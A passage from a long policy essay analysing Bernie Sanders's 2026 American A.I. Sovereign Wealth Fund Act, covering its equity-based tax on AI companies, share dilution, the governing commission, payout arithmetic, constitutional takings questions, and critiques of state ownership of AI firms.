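Sanders would take half of each company through the tax code, whereas Ackerman would confiscate the companies outright. The U.S. Senate bill Sanders published in June 2026, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would create an excise tax that companies pay in their own shares instead of money. The idea came from an article by Bearer-Friend and Polcz. Bearer-Friend told GW Today that the article never specified a rate, so the 50% is Sanders's choice.

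### Which companies would pay

The tax applies to any corporation or partnership whose AI-related business brings in more than $200 million a year in gross receipts (sales before costs). A company that loses billions can therefore still owe the tax. Companies under common ownership count as one, so a large group can't avoid the tax by splitting into companies that each stay under the limit.

Four activities count:

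- AI services: developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 computing operations. The Treasury would adjust that number every year as training methods improve.
- AI data centres: sites that train or run models at scale, plus any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips tend to need.
- AI computing infrastructure: chips, servers, networking and storage equipment for those data centres, or for training and running models at scale.
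- Advanced robotics: machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial tasks at least partly on their own.

The bill would cover far more than the frontier AI developers. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), it would reach Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A maker of warehouse robots or a data centre landlord that never trained a model could also be covered if its sales passed $200 million, because the computing threshold applies only to AI services.

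The bill covers new American companies well, because a start-up founded in 2029 would owe the tax once its sales passed the limit. Its definition doesn't exclude foreign companies, but in practice the bill would not reach Chinese developers.

Most of the rules on foreign companies are about American ones that try to leave. When a foreign company acquires nearly all of an American AI company's property, US tax law would still treat the buyer as American if the old owners hold more than half of the buyer's stock, or if its managers mostly work in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income is there. Groups that already do substantial business in the new home country are exempt. OpenAI could not escape the bill by registering in Bermuda and keeping its offices in San Francisco, but a sale to a foreign buyer that really ran the company from abroad might work.

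Any business that bought more than about $25 million of AI products in a year would have to report its suppliers, which would help the tax authorities find companies that fail to declare themselves. The penalty for not filing a return would be $1 million, which is negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* mistakenly describes this as the penalty for not handing over the shares. The penalty for underpaying would be much harsher, because the Treasury would calculate it as if the tax rate were 60%.

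### How the shares change hands

To give the government half ownership, a company would have to create new shares, because the existing ones belong to its shareholders. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company issues 100 more and gives them all to the fund, which then owns half of the 200 shares. An investor with 10 shares now owns 5% of the company instead of 10%. If the company's total value stays the same, each share loses half its value. Axios pointed out that the investors who lose money this way would include pension funds and the managers of ordinary people's retirement accounts.

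Companies normally need approval from their board or shareholders to issue this many shares, and many have a legal cap on the number they can issue. The bill overrides both. It also bars companies from paying with shares they have bought back, since those would not dilute existing shareholders in the same way.

The tax is "one-time" only in a loose sense. Whenever the company later issued shares, including shares for its own employees, it would have to issue the same number to the fund. Suppose the company in the example sells 20 shares to new investors after paying the tax:

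| | Before the tax | After the tax | After selling 20 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor with 10 shares | 10% | 5% | 4.2% |
| Other original shareholders | 90% | 45% | 37.5% |
| New investors | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Public fund | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Total shares | 100 | 200 | 240 |

The company has to issue 40 shares to sell 20. That matters a lot for developers that pay staff partly in shares and repeatedly raise money from investors to train the next model.

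The government's stake could rise above 50%, although American Action Forum describes it as permanently fixed at that level. If the company bought back 20 shares from private investors after paying the tax, 180 would remain and the fund would own 100 of them, or about 56%. Nothing in the bill would return the extra 6%. Private shareholders who wanted to keep the fund from gaining a majority would therefore have to give up buybacks, one of the main ways large technology companies return cash to investors.

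The fund would receive shares of every class in proportion, so a company couldn't give it only shares with few votes or none. Some technology founders hold shares with extra votes. If a founder has 10 shares with ten votes each, and the company's other 90 shares have one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes and controls the company. After the tax, there would be 380 votes. The fund would have 190 of them, and the founder's 100 would be 26% of the total.

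### Separating AI from everything else

The public's half would cover only a company's AI business, so a company with other businesses would first have to separate the two. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, would have to make each company do this within 90 days of the bill becoming law. A company that crossed the $200 million threshold later would have 90 days from then.

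The AI company could not run any other kind of business. It also could not lend to such a business, own shares in it, form a joint venture with it, or share a director or senior officer with it. An entity engaged in another business could not "hold" the AI company, and the bill sets no minimum size for such a holding. Read literally, this might stop an insurance company from owning a few Anthropic shares. Sanders presumably meant to bar only parent companies, but the text would need to say so.

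Axios compared separating AI from other business to separating online from offline business in 1998, just before the distinction stopped making sense. Google's search engine answers many questions with AI-generated text and sells advertisements next to it, so it is unclear whether search counts as an AI business. Nvidia would have to separate its data-centre chips from its video-game chips, although the same engineers may work on both. Even a willing company would struggle to settle such questions, divide its contracts and staff, and set up two boards in three months.

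The bill may also contain a gap that an unwilling company could exploit. One clause delays the tax until the separation is complete. The next imposes it at the deadline if that comes sooner, but on "the separated entity", which would not exist if the company had failed to separate. The section on separation sets no penalty of its own. A court might well interpret the two clauses sensibly together, but a company with half its shares at stake would have good reason to take the question to court.

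### Who would vote the shares

No citizen would receive a share or a vote under the bill. A seven-member commission would cast the votes on the public's behalf, according to the Associated Press (2026), which saw a summary of the bill before its release. The same article said the plan would effectively make the American public "a major shareholder", which could leave readers thinking that they would become shareholders themselves.

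The bill places this Independent Commission for Democratic AI inside the Treasury. The president would nominate its members from lists that congressional leaders draw up, and the Senate would confirm them:

| Seat | Who submits the list |
|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House |
| Labour representative | Senate majority leader |
| Expert in managing public or institutional funds | Speaker of the House |
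| Expert in AI | Senate majority leader |
| Expert in privacy | Speaker of the House |
| Public safety or national security representative | Senate majority leader |

No more than four members could belong to one party. For the five specialist seats, the leaders would have to consult the senior members of both parties on the relevant committee. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the commission a bipartisan body modelled on the Federal Reserve, but the majority party in each chamber would write every list. When one party held the House, the Senate and the presidency, the opposition could not choose any members. If the bill had passed in the summer of 2026, Republican leaders would have written the lists and Trump would have picked from them. At least three of his picks would have had to come from outside his party, but they could have been independents.

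Members would serve five-year terms. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though courts might not uphold that limit. Members could not own any part of an AI company covered by the tax, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one within five years of leaving. The bill doesn't stagger the first terms, so if the first seven members took office together, their terms would all end together.

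The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, in consultation with the Secretary of Labor. The bill doesn't rank these goals, so the commissioners would have to choose between them when they conflict, for example when a model would bring in a lot of money but threatens many jobs.

They would also appoint the fund's representatives to each company's board. Directors normally have to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, but the fund's directors would have to advance the commission's five goals, even at the shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for it. The same protection would cover decisions of the whole board. If the fund's directors persuaded the others to delay a profitable product for public safety, shareholders could not challenge the delay on that ground.

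The commission would have to publish its votes at least every quarter. A second reporting rule has a drafting mistake. It requires an annual account of what "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company has done there, but the bill bans commissioners from sitting on those boards, so the rule as written applies to no one. It was probably meant for the fund's directors.

Another restriction, which may cause more trouble, bars the commission from using its votes at competing companies in a way that has the effect of coordinating how they compete. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same goals. The restriction could also interfere with the bill's purpose. If the commission thought a certain kind of model was too dangerous to sell and opposed it at both OpenAI and Anthropic, a shareholder could argue that it had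 coordinated two competitors.

### What half the votes can do

With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needs a majority of shareholder votes. If it cast its 100 votes against a merger and all 100 private votes were in favour, the merger would fail, because a tie is not a majority. The fund also could not pass a merger that every private shareholder opposed.

Private shareholders rarely all vote, though. Under the default rules in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, most ordinary resolutions need a majority of only the shares present or represented by proxy. If the owners of 10 private shares stayed away, the fund would win by 100 to 90. Mergers and changes to the company's charter normally need a majority of all shares in existence, so the fund would still be one vote short on those.

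Board elections could give the government more than the equal representation Sanders promised in his op-ed. The bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. Where the candidates with the most votes win, a shareholder with 100 votes against 90 can fill every open seat. A company could adopt rules to prevent this, but the bill contains no such rules.

Executives, supervised by the board, usually decide whether to release a product without a shareholder vote. The fund could therefore stop a dangerous model only if the question reached its directors in time. On an evenly divided board, those directors could defeat a motion to approve the release but could not pass one to forbid it.

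### Where the $1,000 would come from

The bill sets the annual payout at 5% of the fund's average market value, less the cost of running the fund. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the fund would start at $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people.

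But that would use up the whole payout. Health care, education and housing, which Sanders also wants the fund to support, would have to wait until the fund grew. The bill only authorises Congress to spend the money, so it doesn't guarantee anyone a cheque. Congress would still have to pass a law to release the money and could spend it all on something else.

The source of the $350 billion in cash is much less clear. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders said the money would come from the companies' dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. When a reporter asked what would happen if they stayed unprofitable, he replied, "We will see what happens" (Munis, 2026, *Make AI work for ordinary people*).

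A company has to pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so for the public's half to receive $350 billion a year, private shareholders would have to receive another $350 billion. The companies would need to pay out $700 billion a year in total, about fifteen times Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026. Some of the chip and cloud companies make large profits and pay dividends, but those dividends are far less than 5% of their share price. The fund's directors could not force a higher dividend on their own, because they would hold only half the seats on each board.

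The other way to raise cash is to sell shares. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, is sympathetic to public stakes but warned that selling would gradually use up the public's holding. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026), he notes that AI companies typically don't pay dividends, so a government that wants revenue has to sell shares. If the fund met its whole payout by selling 5% of its remaining shares each year, its stake would fall from 50% to 47.5% in the first year and to about 30% after ten.

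The fund's first sale of shares would take it below half and end its guaranteed power to block, so Bearer-Friend and Polcz are too optimistic when they think such a large stake would let it sell shares regularly without diluting its influence. They also suggest using the shares to support government borrowing. This would keep the votes in public hands, but the government would have to repay the loans.

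Under the bill, no payout may "require the sale" of the fund's shares, which seems to leave the commission free to sell them if it chooses. Roll Call and Axios both described the clause a little more broadly, as a ban on selling the shares. Sanders evidently wants the fund to keep them. If it does, and the companies don't pay dividends, the fund will have nothing to pay out.

Avi-Yonah considers two other solutions. The government could use a "golden share", a single share with special powers, to order the company to pay a dividend, though he thinks this would fit poorly with a plan built on ordinary shareholder rights. Or it could collect more shares every year, which might eventually leave private owners with almost nothing.

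The $7 trillion figure deserves some caution. Sanders's office based it on "current valuations", but neither the press release nor the bill's official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, names the companies or shows the calculation. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders' New AI Bill Would Pay Americans $1,000 a Year* reported that the figure came from the valuations of the country's top AI labs, but those can't fully explain it. The companies would have to be worth $14 trillion together for half to be worth $7 trillion. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and OpenAI at somewhat more than $850 billion, so half of both would be about $0.9 trillion, roughly an eighth of the $7 trillion.

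Most of the fund's value would therefore have to come from chip makers, cloud companies and other large technology businesses. It is unclear whether the estimate leaves out the non-AI parts of those companies, as the bill requires. The estimate also uses share prices from before the tax, and investors might pay less for a company once half of its directors could put other goals ahead of profit.

Taxpayers would not lose an investment in a crash, because the government would pay nothing for the shares. "We're not buying it. We're getting it," Sanders told reporters. People who had come to rely on the annual payment would still lose income. The bill prohibits using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could pay for a rescue with other money.

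### Norway and Alaska

At $7 trillion, the Sanders fund would be more than three times the size of Norway's. It resembles the Norwegian and Alaskan oil funds most in how it would use its money. The Alaska Permanent Fund, which Schena puts at $91 billion, has collected part of the state's oil wealth since 1976 and paid residents a dividend since 1982. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, noted that Alaska is the only precedent Sanders offers for paying citizens directly.

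Those payments have varied widely from year to year. Alaskans received $3,284 each in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill's findings, and the state set the 2026 payment at $1,200. The fund also helps pay for the state budget, so dividends and public services come from the same money.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whose criticism Leddy reports, points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds with revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas the Sanders bill would take shares that belong to private investors. Anyone who accepts the inheritance argument will reply that the public already had a claim on AI, but no court or law has yet recognised that claim as ownership in the way the law recognises a state's title to its oil fields.

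Oil revenue also arrives as cash, which lets a fund buy many different investments. Alaska's fund got its money from oil and now holds shares, bonds and property around the world, contrary to Bearer-Friend's statement to GW Today that it is principally invested in the state's natural resources. Norway's fund invests only abroad and usually owns a small percentage of each company. A fall in the oil price reduces both funds' future income but doesn't wipe out their savings. The Sanders fund would start with shares in one industry, and if it kept them all, an AI crash would reduce both its savings and its income.

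The oil funds also don't run the oil companies. Norway's government owns about two thirds of Equinor, the country's main oil producer, but a ministry, not the fund, holds those shares. Sanders would have the same seven people manage the public's savings and use its votes to change how the AI companies behave, sometimes in ways that make the savings worth less. Norway and Alaska show that a government can save resource wealth for decades and share the returns, but they offer little guidance on how a savings fund would run half of an industry.

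### Where the bill stands

Sanders introduced the bill alone, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee the same day. In August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed no cosponsors and no further action. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman like the idea of a public stake but favour a voluntary one, and Altman told Sanders he could not support a 50% stake.

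The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires. Sanders, whose Senate term runs until 2031, could reintroduce his bill in the next Congress, where it would get a new number and start again in committee. He could also use the new version to correct the drafting mistakes and explain where the cash would come from.

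## Would it be lawful, and are governments good owners?

If the Sanders bill passed, the companies would almost certainly challenge it in court. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which usually means the market price. The government doesn't have to compensate people for taxes, so the case would depend on whether a law that makes companies hand over half their shares counts as a tax.

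### A tax or a taking?

In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, law professor Somin (2026) argues that the plan is obviously unlawful. Shares are private property, Somin argues, and seizing part of them is a taking, just as seizing half of somebody's house would be. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking when New York required a landlord to accept cable television equipment that covered a tiny part of the roof. Somin adds that calling the measure a tax can't change this, because the government could then take a whole house as a tax payable in "land-use rights". Sanders also openly wants a say in how the companies behave, which an ordinary tax doesn't give.

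*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, may be an even bigger problem. To keep raisin prices up, the government told growers to hand over 47% of their crop one year and 30% the next. The Supreme Court found that this was a taking, even though growers kept a claim on some of the proceeds. It also rejected the government's argument that growers who disliked the rule could sell something other than raisins. Wake (2020) concludes that the government can't make the right to do business depend on giving up specific assets. A company that has to surrender half its shares because it sells AI is in a rather similar position.

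Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who defend the bill, say a tax paid in shares "readily fits" the precedent of *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929). In that case, the Court let Maryland collect 10% of oyster packers' empty shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. Polcz helped draft the bill, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill Based on Professor Polcz's Research*, so the two are not neutral.

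The oyster case is weaker than they suggest. The Court discussed it in the raisin case and said it was different, partly because Maryland owned the wild oysters it was charging packers for. The packers could also owe the value of the shells in money. Echeverria and Blumm (2016), in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, describe the raisin decision as an endorsement of state ownership of wildlife. Sanders could compare training data to the oysters, but no court has yet accepted that the public owns training data.

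In their longer academic article, Bearer-Friend and Polcz were more cautious and called fungibility the most substantial hurdle. An asset is fungible if one unit is as good as another, as with dollars. On one reading of the cases, the government is taxing people when it demands fungible assets and taking their property when it demands a particular thing. Investors often treat listed shares as equivalent to cash, but no court has decided whether they count as fungible for this purpose. Anthropic's shares have had a public market price only since November 2026. OpenAI's shares still have none, and shares in a newly separated Google AI company wouldn't have one either.

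This defence also conflicts with the purpose of the bill. If shares were as good as cash, the government could accept $10 billion in cash, or in OpenAI shares, in place of $10 billion of Anthropic shares. But Sanders wants the government to have votes at every company, and it can only get them by holding that company's own shares.

Glogower (2024), a scholar of tax law, lists three signs that a levy is a taking: it falls on a particular owner, it applies to a particular piece of property, or it pays for a particular purpose. The first sign points away from a taking here, because the bill covers every company above a sales threshold. The second points toward one, and the third probably does too, because companies must hand over shares, which go into a special fund.

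Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that issuing new shares lowers the value of existing shares but doesn't take them from anyone. That may affect who can sue. When AIG's former chief executive challenged the government's stake in the insurer, an appeals court ruled in 2017 that the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. But OpenAI or Anthropic could still sue on its own behalf, and would have a strong reason to.

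The 50% rate is less of a legal problem than it looks, because courts have generally left tax rates to Congress. Some conservative lawyers argue that even a progressive income tax is a taking, but Kades points out in *The Natural Property Rights Straitjacket* that their argument would also forbid regressive taxes, which take a smaller share of income from the rich.

Even if the measure is a tax, it may be a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. A state with 12% of the people would have to pay 12% of the tax, which would make little sense for an industry concentrated in California. An excise, which is a tax on an activity, is exempt from this rule, and the bill calls its tax an excise. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that the economic effect of their tax would be more like that of a property tax. In *Moore v. United States* (2024),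 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on certain foreign profits but left open how far Congress can tax wealth. Glogower thinks the Court should read the rule for direct taxes narrowly, as it used to, but worries that *Moore* has cast doubt on that reading.

Somin is probably right that the bill as written would fail, though Reason, which published the article, also published the concession that the line between a tax and a taking can be "fuzzy". Congress could improve the bill's chances by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies pay in shares if they preferred. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), a county had sold a woman's $40,000 flat to collect a $15,000 tax debt. The Supreme Court objected only to the county keeping the extra $25,000. If the tax were set in dollars, a company with a lot of cash, such as Nvidia, could pay in money and keep the government off its board, giving the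 public revenue but no votes.

### What half would cost

The government could avoid the takings dispute by paying. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) put OpenAI's latest private valuation target at $1.25 trillion. At those valuations, half of each company would cost about $1.5 trillion in total.

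Estimates for the whole industry vary widely. In June, the Washington Examiner valued half of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion. The Fulcrum calculated that 5% of six companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, would be worth around $800 billion, so half would be worth about $8 trillion. The higher figure covers everything those companies do, from video-game chips to office software, while the lower one is too low to include all of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia at close to their market value.

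The government would have to borrow the money. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that sovereign wealth funds earned about 6.7% a year between 2012 and 2022, roughly 2.7 percentage points more than the United States pays to borrow. That implies an interest rate of about 4%.

| What the government buys half of | Price | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | $60 billion |
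| Top seven AI companies (Washington Examiner) | $2.5 trillion | $100 billion |
| All AI businesses under the bill (Sanders's estimate) | $7 trillion | $280 billion |
| Six large technology companies (The Fulcrum) | $8 trillion | $320 billion |

The government would own shares worth what it paid, but the dividends would not cover the interest. Even supporters of the bill expect dividends of only tens of billions a year from a $7 trillion fund, so taxpayers would have to cover most of the $280 billion in interest until the shares rose enough to sell at a profit. A purchase would also pay today's owners in full, so the public would share in future growth, but none of the wealth that AI has already created would move from billionaires to anyone else.

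A company can also hand over shares voluntarily or under pressure. The Trump administration obtained 10% of the chip maker Intel in a deal that replaced an earlier government grant. Somin thinks such deals raise legal problems of their own but are less obviously unconstitutional than the Sanders plan. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* warns that they can become "rule by deal", and says the government should first have clear legal authority, a clear purpose, no better tool and a plan for selling the shares. The Sanders fund would not meet the last condition because it is meant to be permanent.

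### One owner for every competitor

The government might be a bad owner regardless of who legally has to pay for the shares. American Action Forum objects that one fund would own half of every large AI company, so it would have little reason to want them to compete. Suppose OpenAI could earn an extra $10 billion by cutting its prices and taking customers from Anthropic, which would lose $12 billion. OpenAI's private owners would want the price cut. A fund that owned half of each company would gain $5 billion from OpenAI and lose $6 billion from Anthropic, so it would be better off if OpenAI didn't cut its prices.

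The think tank is wrong to say that this kind of common ownership is generally illegal. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a competition law from 1914, stops one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies. It doesn't stop an investor from owning shares in both, as index funds routinely do. The Sanders fund could appoint different people to each board, but US competition authorities have argued that Section 8 also covers an investor that does this. Congress could exempt the fund, but that would remove a safeguard for competition without removing the fund's incentive to weaken it.

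The evidence from private investors is mixed. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated that common ownership of US airlines raised fares by 3% to 7% on the average route. Other economists re-examined the airline data and found no such effect. If the effect is real, it could be larger in AI, because a fund with half the votes and its own directors would have far more influence than the airlines' investors did.

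A public owner doesn't have to want higher profits, though. The bill directs the commission to promote fair competition, and cheap AI also helps voters. But Sanders has promised those voters an annual payment, which high prices would help fund.

Some supporters reply that the realistic alternative is a private monopoly. Training a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies can do it, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect AI to produce monopolies with extreme concentrations of wealth. If they are right, there will be little competition for the fund to damage. But in late 2026 the companies were still competing for customers. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* describes a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, with cheap Chinese models pushing prices down further. The companies are already not fully independent, since Google is both a competitor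 of Anthropic and one of its big investors. The monopoly argument is therefore a forecast, and a reason to let the government act later if it proves correct.

### Politics in the boardroom

Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expects political decisions to replace commercial ones. Officials would have to choose which companies deserve support and which uses of AI are acceptable. Companies would spend more effort pleasing officials and less improving their products, and established companies would ask the government, now their part-owner, to keep rivals out.

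Thierer quotes reports in which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that state-owned companies suffer from "undue hands-on and politically motivated ownership interference" and warned that politicians use them for patronage and to finance campaigns. The OECD knows a lot about state-owned companies, so this is good evidence that the risk is real. But it doesn't tell all governments to sell their companies. Its guidelines advise them to keep ownership separate from regulation, state any public goals openly and let boards run the business. Sanders's commission would follow some of this advice by publishing its votes. It would depart from the rest by giving its directors five public goals and letting them decide which to favor.

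Thierer's history is less convincing. He relies on the economist Alfred Kahn, who warned of regulatory capture in 1971 and later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board. The board set airline fares and routes and admitted no new major airline between 1938 and 1978, and Kahn concluded that the government should abolish it. But the airlines were privately owned, so the example shows what can go wrong with regulation. Thierer himself recommends general regulation as an alternative to public ownership.

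The bill would require a company to give the fund a free share for every new share it sells, which could slow investment. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and has 200 shares worth $1 billion each. It sells 20 new shares to build a $20 billion data centre and gives the fund another 20. There are now 240 shares, so the data centre must add $40 billion to the company's value, twice what it cost, for the existing private shareholders to break even. They would reject many worthwhile projects, or borrow the money instead.

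Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect less investment too, though they think AI is lucrative enough to bear the tax. They also had a smaller stake in mind and did "not envision a controlling interest".

Google could not easily fill the gap with advertising profits, because the bill would separate its AI business from its other businesses. R Street is right that this would cut off a major source of money for AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic would pay the tax in shares, so R Street is wrong to describe it as a charge on sales that would drain their cash.

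Lenders may also assume that the government will rescue a company it half owns, whatever the bill says about bailouts. They would then lend more cheaply and with less scrutiny, and managers could take bigger risks. R Street points to US government-sponsored lenders, whose bonds stated that the government did not guarantee them. The government still rescued some of these lenders, including the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. A president facing an election would have another reason to prop up AI companies if voters were waiting for their cheques.

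Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, make much the same democratic case for public stakes as Sanders does. Wilkins runs the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, and Tucker works there. They cite a climate fund created under President Biden to show how slow the alternatives can be. The fund took two years to commit its grants, and Trump then cancelled it. By contrast, Trump's special share in U.S. Steel got results within months at the plant in Granite City, Illinois.

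Both sides use Granite City as evidence. Wilkins and Tucker say it shows a government protecting union jobs, while Thierer says the plant was unprofitable and sees political meddling. Both descriptions can be true. An owner who saves jobs at a loss is doing what many voters want, but someone has to cover the loss, and an AI company under the same pressure might keep offering an outdated product because people in a swing state work on it.

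Wilkins and Tucker admit that a centrist government might never vote against management, and that a Trump-like one might use the shares to enrich the president's family. They want Congress to oversee how the government votes its shares. That would help only if Congress were willing to confront the president, and a Congress controlled by the president's party often isn't.

### Who decides what the chatbot says

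David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is more worried about information than money. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Control over an AI model goes further than a social media company's power to delete posts, because the model writes the answers itself. Sacks fears that a government with such control could rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour.

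Some systematic evidence for this comes from older media. Djankov and colleagues (2003) studied media ownership in 97 countries and found that state ownership was associated with less press freedom. But dictators tend to take control of newspapers, so state ownership may be a symptom of repression as much as a cause. Democracies such as Britain have had public broadcasters for decades and kept a free press.

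Governments can also put pressure on companies they don't own. Thierer notes that the head of the US broadcasting regulator has threatened the licences of private stations over their coverage of the Iran war. But a private station can refuse and go to court. If the government owned half of the station and appointed half its directors, it could apply pressure from inside, and the public might never hear about it. Sacks's warning therefore applies to any stake that brings votes or secret influence, including the stakes his former boss was negotiating, and much less to a fund that only collects dividends.

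### The record of public owners

The best comparisons of public and private companies are evidence against the Sanders model. Boardman and Vining (1989) studied the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States. State-owned companies performed substantially worse than similar private ones, and companies with mixed ownership did no better than fully state-owned ones and often did worse. Owners who disagree about a company's purpose may be worse than a single owner with an unusual purpose. The results are old, and governments often own companies because the companies are struggling or have duties that lose money. Even so, the Sanders model is close to the mixed type that did worst, since profit-seeking investors would own half of each company and a commission with five other goals would own the other half.

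Supporters prefer to compare the fund with public pension funds. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that American public pension funds hold $5.3 trillion, own shares in many companies and already influence how those companies behave. Many of these funds earn less than private ones because they have other priorities too. Bearer-Friend and Polcz don't mind this, since they want the fund to do more than make money. But a pension fund owes a duty to its pensioners, and it spreads its savings over thousands of investments, so a bad decision at one company does little harm.

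The Norwegian fund that Wilkins and Tucker admire is similar. It is usually a small shareholder in the more than 7,000 companies it presses to cut their emissions to net zero by 2050. These funds are good evidence that a public body can hold shares honestly for decades, but not that it could help run OpenAI.

The US government has had bigger stakes, but the Roosevelt Institute says it had no consistent idea of how to behave as a shareholder during the financial crisis. Most other nationalisations were of coal mines, railways, banks and steelworks, where the technology changed slowly and the main assets could not be moved.

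Two technology companies are closer to AI, and their results were opposite. France nationalised the computer maker Bull in 1982, and Bull then lost a lot of money and needed repeated rescues, though it had been in trouble before and many private computer makers also failed in those years. Taiwan's government provided nearly half of the capital for the chip maker TSMC in 1987, and TSMC became the world's most advanced chip manufacturer. It had an experienced chief executive, foreign customers and a government that let it act like a business. So a half-public company can lead a fast-moving industry, at least if the government puts in money and mostly stays out of the way, whereas Sanders would put in no money and would want to intervene.

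Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as another sign that state involvement needn't slow research. This is weak evidence, because a private hedge fund founded and financed DeepSeek.

In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) expects nationalised laboratories to be slower and less capable because bureaucracies reward caution, whereas research depends on trying things that often fail. This is plausible for product development, but governments have run some very ambitious research, including the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings. Those projects had a clear goal and a generous budget, and didn't have to sell anything. They are better evidence about a public laboratory than about a company with millions of customers that is half owned by the government.

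Foreign customers, such as a European ministry, may also hesitate to rely on an AI company that is half owned by the US government. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), a reply to Tucker on a trade law blog, raises this concern in its title. If foreign customers built or bought their own systems, the fund's shares would lose value and the United States would lose influence over how other countries use AI.

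Researchers could also resign, and much of an AI developer's value lies in them, whereas a government that nationalises a coal mine gets the coal. The Sanders bill would halve the value of researchers' existing shares and make it expensive for the company to compensate them with new ones.

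## Would state shareholding give the public control?

Free-market critics object that the Sanders fund would interfere too much in AI companies, but some socialists have the opposite objection. They want public control of AI, often more of it than Sanders does, but doubt that state shareholding would give it to the public.

### Control without ownership

Cecilia Rikap of University College London argued in Jacobin that owning AI companies is not the same as controlling them, according to *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, a July 2026 article there that largely agrees with her. She studies how large technology companies steer other companies without buying them.

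A company can control a business without owning it. A hotel franchisor, for example, may own none of the buildings, but it owns the brand, so it can set rules for every hotel and take a share of the revenue. In *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, written in 2024 for the British think tank Common Wealth, Rikap described AI start-ups as similarly dependent on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The three companies provided two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. They also give start-ups credits for their cloud services, which rent out computing power over the internet. A start-up that builds its product on these services then finds it hard to leave.

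Rikap puts the three companies' share of the world cloud market at 65%. They also influenced research. Academics at around 100 universities and public research bodies also worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta, and nine of the 39 members of the organising committee of NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference, were from Google.

OpenAI is her main example. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to leave with him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board gave Altman his job back on 22 November. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it backed down because the staff could leave and Microsoft had the computers they needed. Directors appointed by the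 government could be forced to back down in the same way.

Rikap called OpenAI a Microsoft "satellite", which now looks too strong because OpenAI has since signed huge computing contracts with Oracle and Amazon, giving each supplier less power over it. Part of her argument also doesn't apply to the Sanders bill, which would take half of the cloud companies' AI businesses as well as half of the developers. Her argument is a stronger objection to small stakes, such as the 5% of OpenAI that the company has offered to the government, because the suppliers would stay in private hands.

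In Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), Rikap adds that the government can't easily direct companies that run the government's computer systems. Microsoft's active contracts with the Defense Department were worth about $1.5 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly half a percent of the company's annual revenue. Ending the relationship would be much harder for the department than for Microsoft. Rikap accepts, however, that public stakes might give the government more leverage in negotiations.

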